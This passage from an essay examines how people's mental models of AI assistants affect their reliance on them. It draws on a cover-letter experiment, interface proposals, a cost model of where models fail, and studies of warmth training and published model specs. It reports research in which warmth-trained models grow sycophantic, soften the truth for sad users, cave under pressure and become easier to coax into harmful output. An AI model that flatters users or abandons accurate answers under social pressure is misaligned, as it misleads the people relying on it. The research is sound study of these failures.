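Using Theta also changed some people's beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who rated models after answering the questions gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them beforehand. A few minutes with an unreliable system lowered these ratings, which the machine video had not done.

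### Knowing more and checking less

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more mistakes if they know how a system works. Its 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model suggests likely continuations of the text and that the platform filters them before displaying them.

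Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. Whenever they pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions, so someone choosing at random would pick a faulty one 40% of the time.

In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew the mechanism were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. The result was the opposite in the main experiment, where people who had watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more language errors. A larger share of the suggestions they accepted was also faulty, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were equally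 relevant and clear.

So if knowing more about the mechanism had any effect, it made people check less. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent. The group that received it rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Participants in both groups had noticed the mistakes, so not knowing about them is unlikely to be the reason.

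The result needs repeating with more people. Two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group, and this difference could have affected the number of errors. The researchers found no sign that native language explained the mistakes people accepted, but a sample of 48 could easily be too small to detect such an effect. The longer video may also have tired people.

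Another reason not to conclude that accurate knowledge is harmful is that the longer video apparently left out the step that put mistakes into the suggestions. It explained the language model and the filter, and viewers may have taken "filtered" to mean checked for quality. Like the husband who understood the thermostat but not heat loss, these participants had a better understanding of one part of the system but didn't know about the part that mattered for their decision.

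### Untested proposals

So and colleagues, who pointed out the small type of Claude's AI notice, propose replacing the chat window's person-like design with other metaphors. Their proposals range from interfaces that expose the data, human labour and energy behind an answer to interfaces so exaggeratedly human that they make users uneasy. They sketched animations that would illustrate part of how a model generates its reply while the user waits for it. They also point to existing objects, such as a feathered parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that the words are imitation, and a boombox that uses a language model to create music for a dancer.

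The team has not tested whether these design ideas improve anyone's decisions. Some have aims other than helping people predict what a system will do. Learning how much water a data centre uses may affect whether a person wants to use an assistant, but it doesn't help them judge whether an answer is right. The proposal also cites research in which showing users several responses reduced overreliance, but the cover-letter writers had up to five suggestions to choose from and still accepted faulty ones, so offering a choice doesn't guarantee that people will check.

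Lin proposes teaching a minimal model of how these systems work, built on four distinctions:

- between how developers first trained a model and what the finished product can do;
- between the whole range of answers a model might give and the one it happened to give;
- between information in the weights, in the current conversation and in separate storage;
- between doing a task well and being an agent with aims.

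Each comes with a practical question, such as where a product stores information and how it reuses that information. But a user would not learn from the scheme that a model good at proofs may miscount mugs in a picture.

Lin applied the scheme to publishers' AI policies, not to users' decisions. To test it on users, researchers could teach it to half of a group, give everyone tasks in which the person-like picture and the accurate one lead to different actions, and compare the two halves' regret. A quiz about the mechanism would not be enough, since the cover-letter writers who did better on such a quiz still made more errors.

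### Failing where people expect failure

The alternative is to leave people's expectations alone and change the system. Developers usually try to raise a model's accuracy across all questions. To fit the model to its users, they would also have to consider which questions people will bring to it. Suppose that a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses *c*. If a user brings *n*(*x*) questions of kind *x*, and the model answers a share *p*(*x*) of them correctly, its value to the user is

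the sum over all kinds *x* of *n*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) − *c*(1 − *p*(*x*))]

The number of questions a user asks, *n*(*x*), depends on what the user has seen the model do. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user asks it everything because it can do the first two. A developer could change that model in several ways.

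| Change to the model | What the user asks | Value | Value if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 300 questions | 200 − 100*c* | −300 |
| It also fails at multivariable calculus | 100 arithmetic questions | 100 | 100 |
| It declines single-variable calculus | All 300 questions | 200 | 200 |
| It learns single-variable calculus | All 300 questions | 300 | 300 |

The second row represents training a model to fail where people expect it to fail. This removes a real ability, but the user is better off whenever a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. Filling the gap is better still, but the developer may not know how to fill it or that it exists.

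Declining to answer seems a good compromise, but the model has to recognise the questions it would get wrong, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never declined, even when a mistake carried a heavy penalty. Users may also take a refusal as a sign that the model can't do harder calculus either. They would then stop asking harder calculus questions, and the value would fall back to 100.

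A developer could also make a model's mistakes look more human without making them less frequent or easier to predict. Parents trusted Dewey more when it seemed to have misunderstood them the way a person might. That trust was justified in Dewey's case, but the same change would make an inaccurate chatbot more dangerous.

### Training models to be warmer

Many companies make their assistants friendly, which fits the picture of an assistant as a helpful person. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions,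 conspiracy theories and medical questions.

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The table shows how much more often the warm versions were wrong.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
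| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. To check whether warmth rather than the extra training was the cause, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower.

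The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its 2025 preprint had a more definite title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The published abstract still gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, well above the average increase of 7.4 points for plain questions.

The warm models became more like people in one respect, since people often soften the truth for a friend who is sad. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this from human text, or from raters who reward kindness over correctness. But a kind friend might avoid an argument about the shape of the Earth without agreeing that it is flat, and a doctor who becomes friendlier doesn't lose medical knowledge. A user who welcomed the warmer manner as a sign of better intentions would have been relying on a less accurate adviser.

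### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused much of the decline. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and a third varied the tone with the subject. The table gives the average score of the three models on three of the tests that Ibrahim's team used.

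| | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Training on the original replies did as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations used for training and the short test questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm replies. Practice on similar questions would be expected to produce some of this improvement.

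Tone still affected honesty. One test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. After training on the matched examples, the uniformly warm versions scored 9 to 23 points lower than the original models in all three families, and they always scored lower than the versions with varied tone.

Training without warmth did little harm in the first study, which used cold replies rewritten to be concise, but a lot in the second, which used unedited replies. The second study also used different models and about ten times as many conversations. Data mismatch also doesn't readily explain why the first study's warm models did especially badly with sad users. Warmth probably causes some of the loss, but Ibrahim's figures may not apply to other ways of making a model warm. They also come from older models and simpler training than large companies use.

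Warmth training may also make models easier to misuse. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that it made models easier to talk into producing harmful material, although Ibrahim's team had found almost no change in how often models refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to train on conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, so that the model doesn't learn to associate warmth with giving in.

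Both this remedy and the varied tone imitate something considerate people do. A good doctor, for example, is gentle about a patient's fear and exact about the dose. A model that learned the same distinction would fit the person-like picture better than one that is warm about everything.

### Published descriptions of an assistant's character

Users could also base their predictions on what developers say they are trying to build. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls the Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". The new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar purpose.

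Someone who relies on such a document is taking Dennett's design stance, which works only if the makers built what they intended. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Experiments have had mixed results on how far character training carries over to new situations.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Spec includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. A user might infer that an assistant that sounds sure is probably right. Only tests of the assistant can justify that inference, and it would have been wrong for many models in the earlier experiments on stated confidence.

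The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Users can easily turn a specific rule into a prediction, and can tell when a model breaks it. They have to interpret a value such as care, and will tend to fill in the details from what a caring person would do. That may work if the model's judgement resembles a person's, but the document can't establish that it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Users most need help with prediction in those cases.

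The documents are more useful for deciding what counts as a fault. If a developer has promised honesty and its assistant flatters a user, the user doesn't have to wonder whether the flattery was intended, and can hold the developer to its promise.

### What each remedy costs

Correcting people's pictures of a system takes effort from every user. The longer video in the cover-letter experiment took about five more minutes than the shorter one. Five minutes for each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 would total over 40 million hours, and the next update could make some of the lesson outdated. The effort might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough bad decisions, but the video experiments changed beliefs and attitudes more clearly than they improved reliance.

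Changing the system takes more work from the developer than changing the user's picture, but almost none from the user. It also helps people who would never watch a video. The danger is that users who see the system succeed in the cases the developer worked on will trust it in other cases too.

Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 and always catches a mistake, while a mistake that gets through costs 100. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, trusting it unchecked loses 5 on average, so its user sensibly checks everything and loses 1 per answer. The developer then reduces the error rate on familiar tasks to 0.5%. Not checking now loses only 0.5 on those tasks, so the user stops. But if a share *u* of the tasks are of an untested kind on which the assistant is still wrong 5% of the time, and the user can't tell them apart, the average loss is

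0.5(1 − *u*) + 5*u*

This is more than 1 when *u* is above 1/9, and the user is then worse off than before the improvement, even though the assistant is better at most tasks and no worse at any. An opponent who chooses the tasks can make them all of the untested kind, which raises the loss to 5 per answer.
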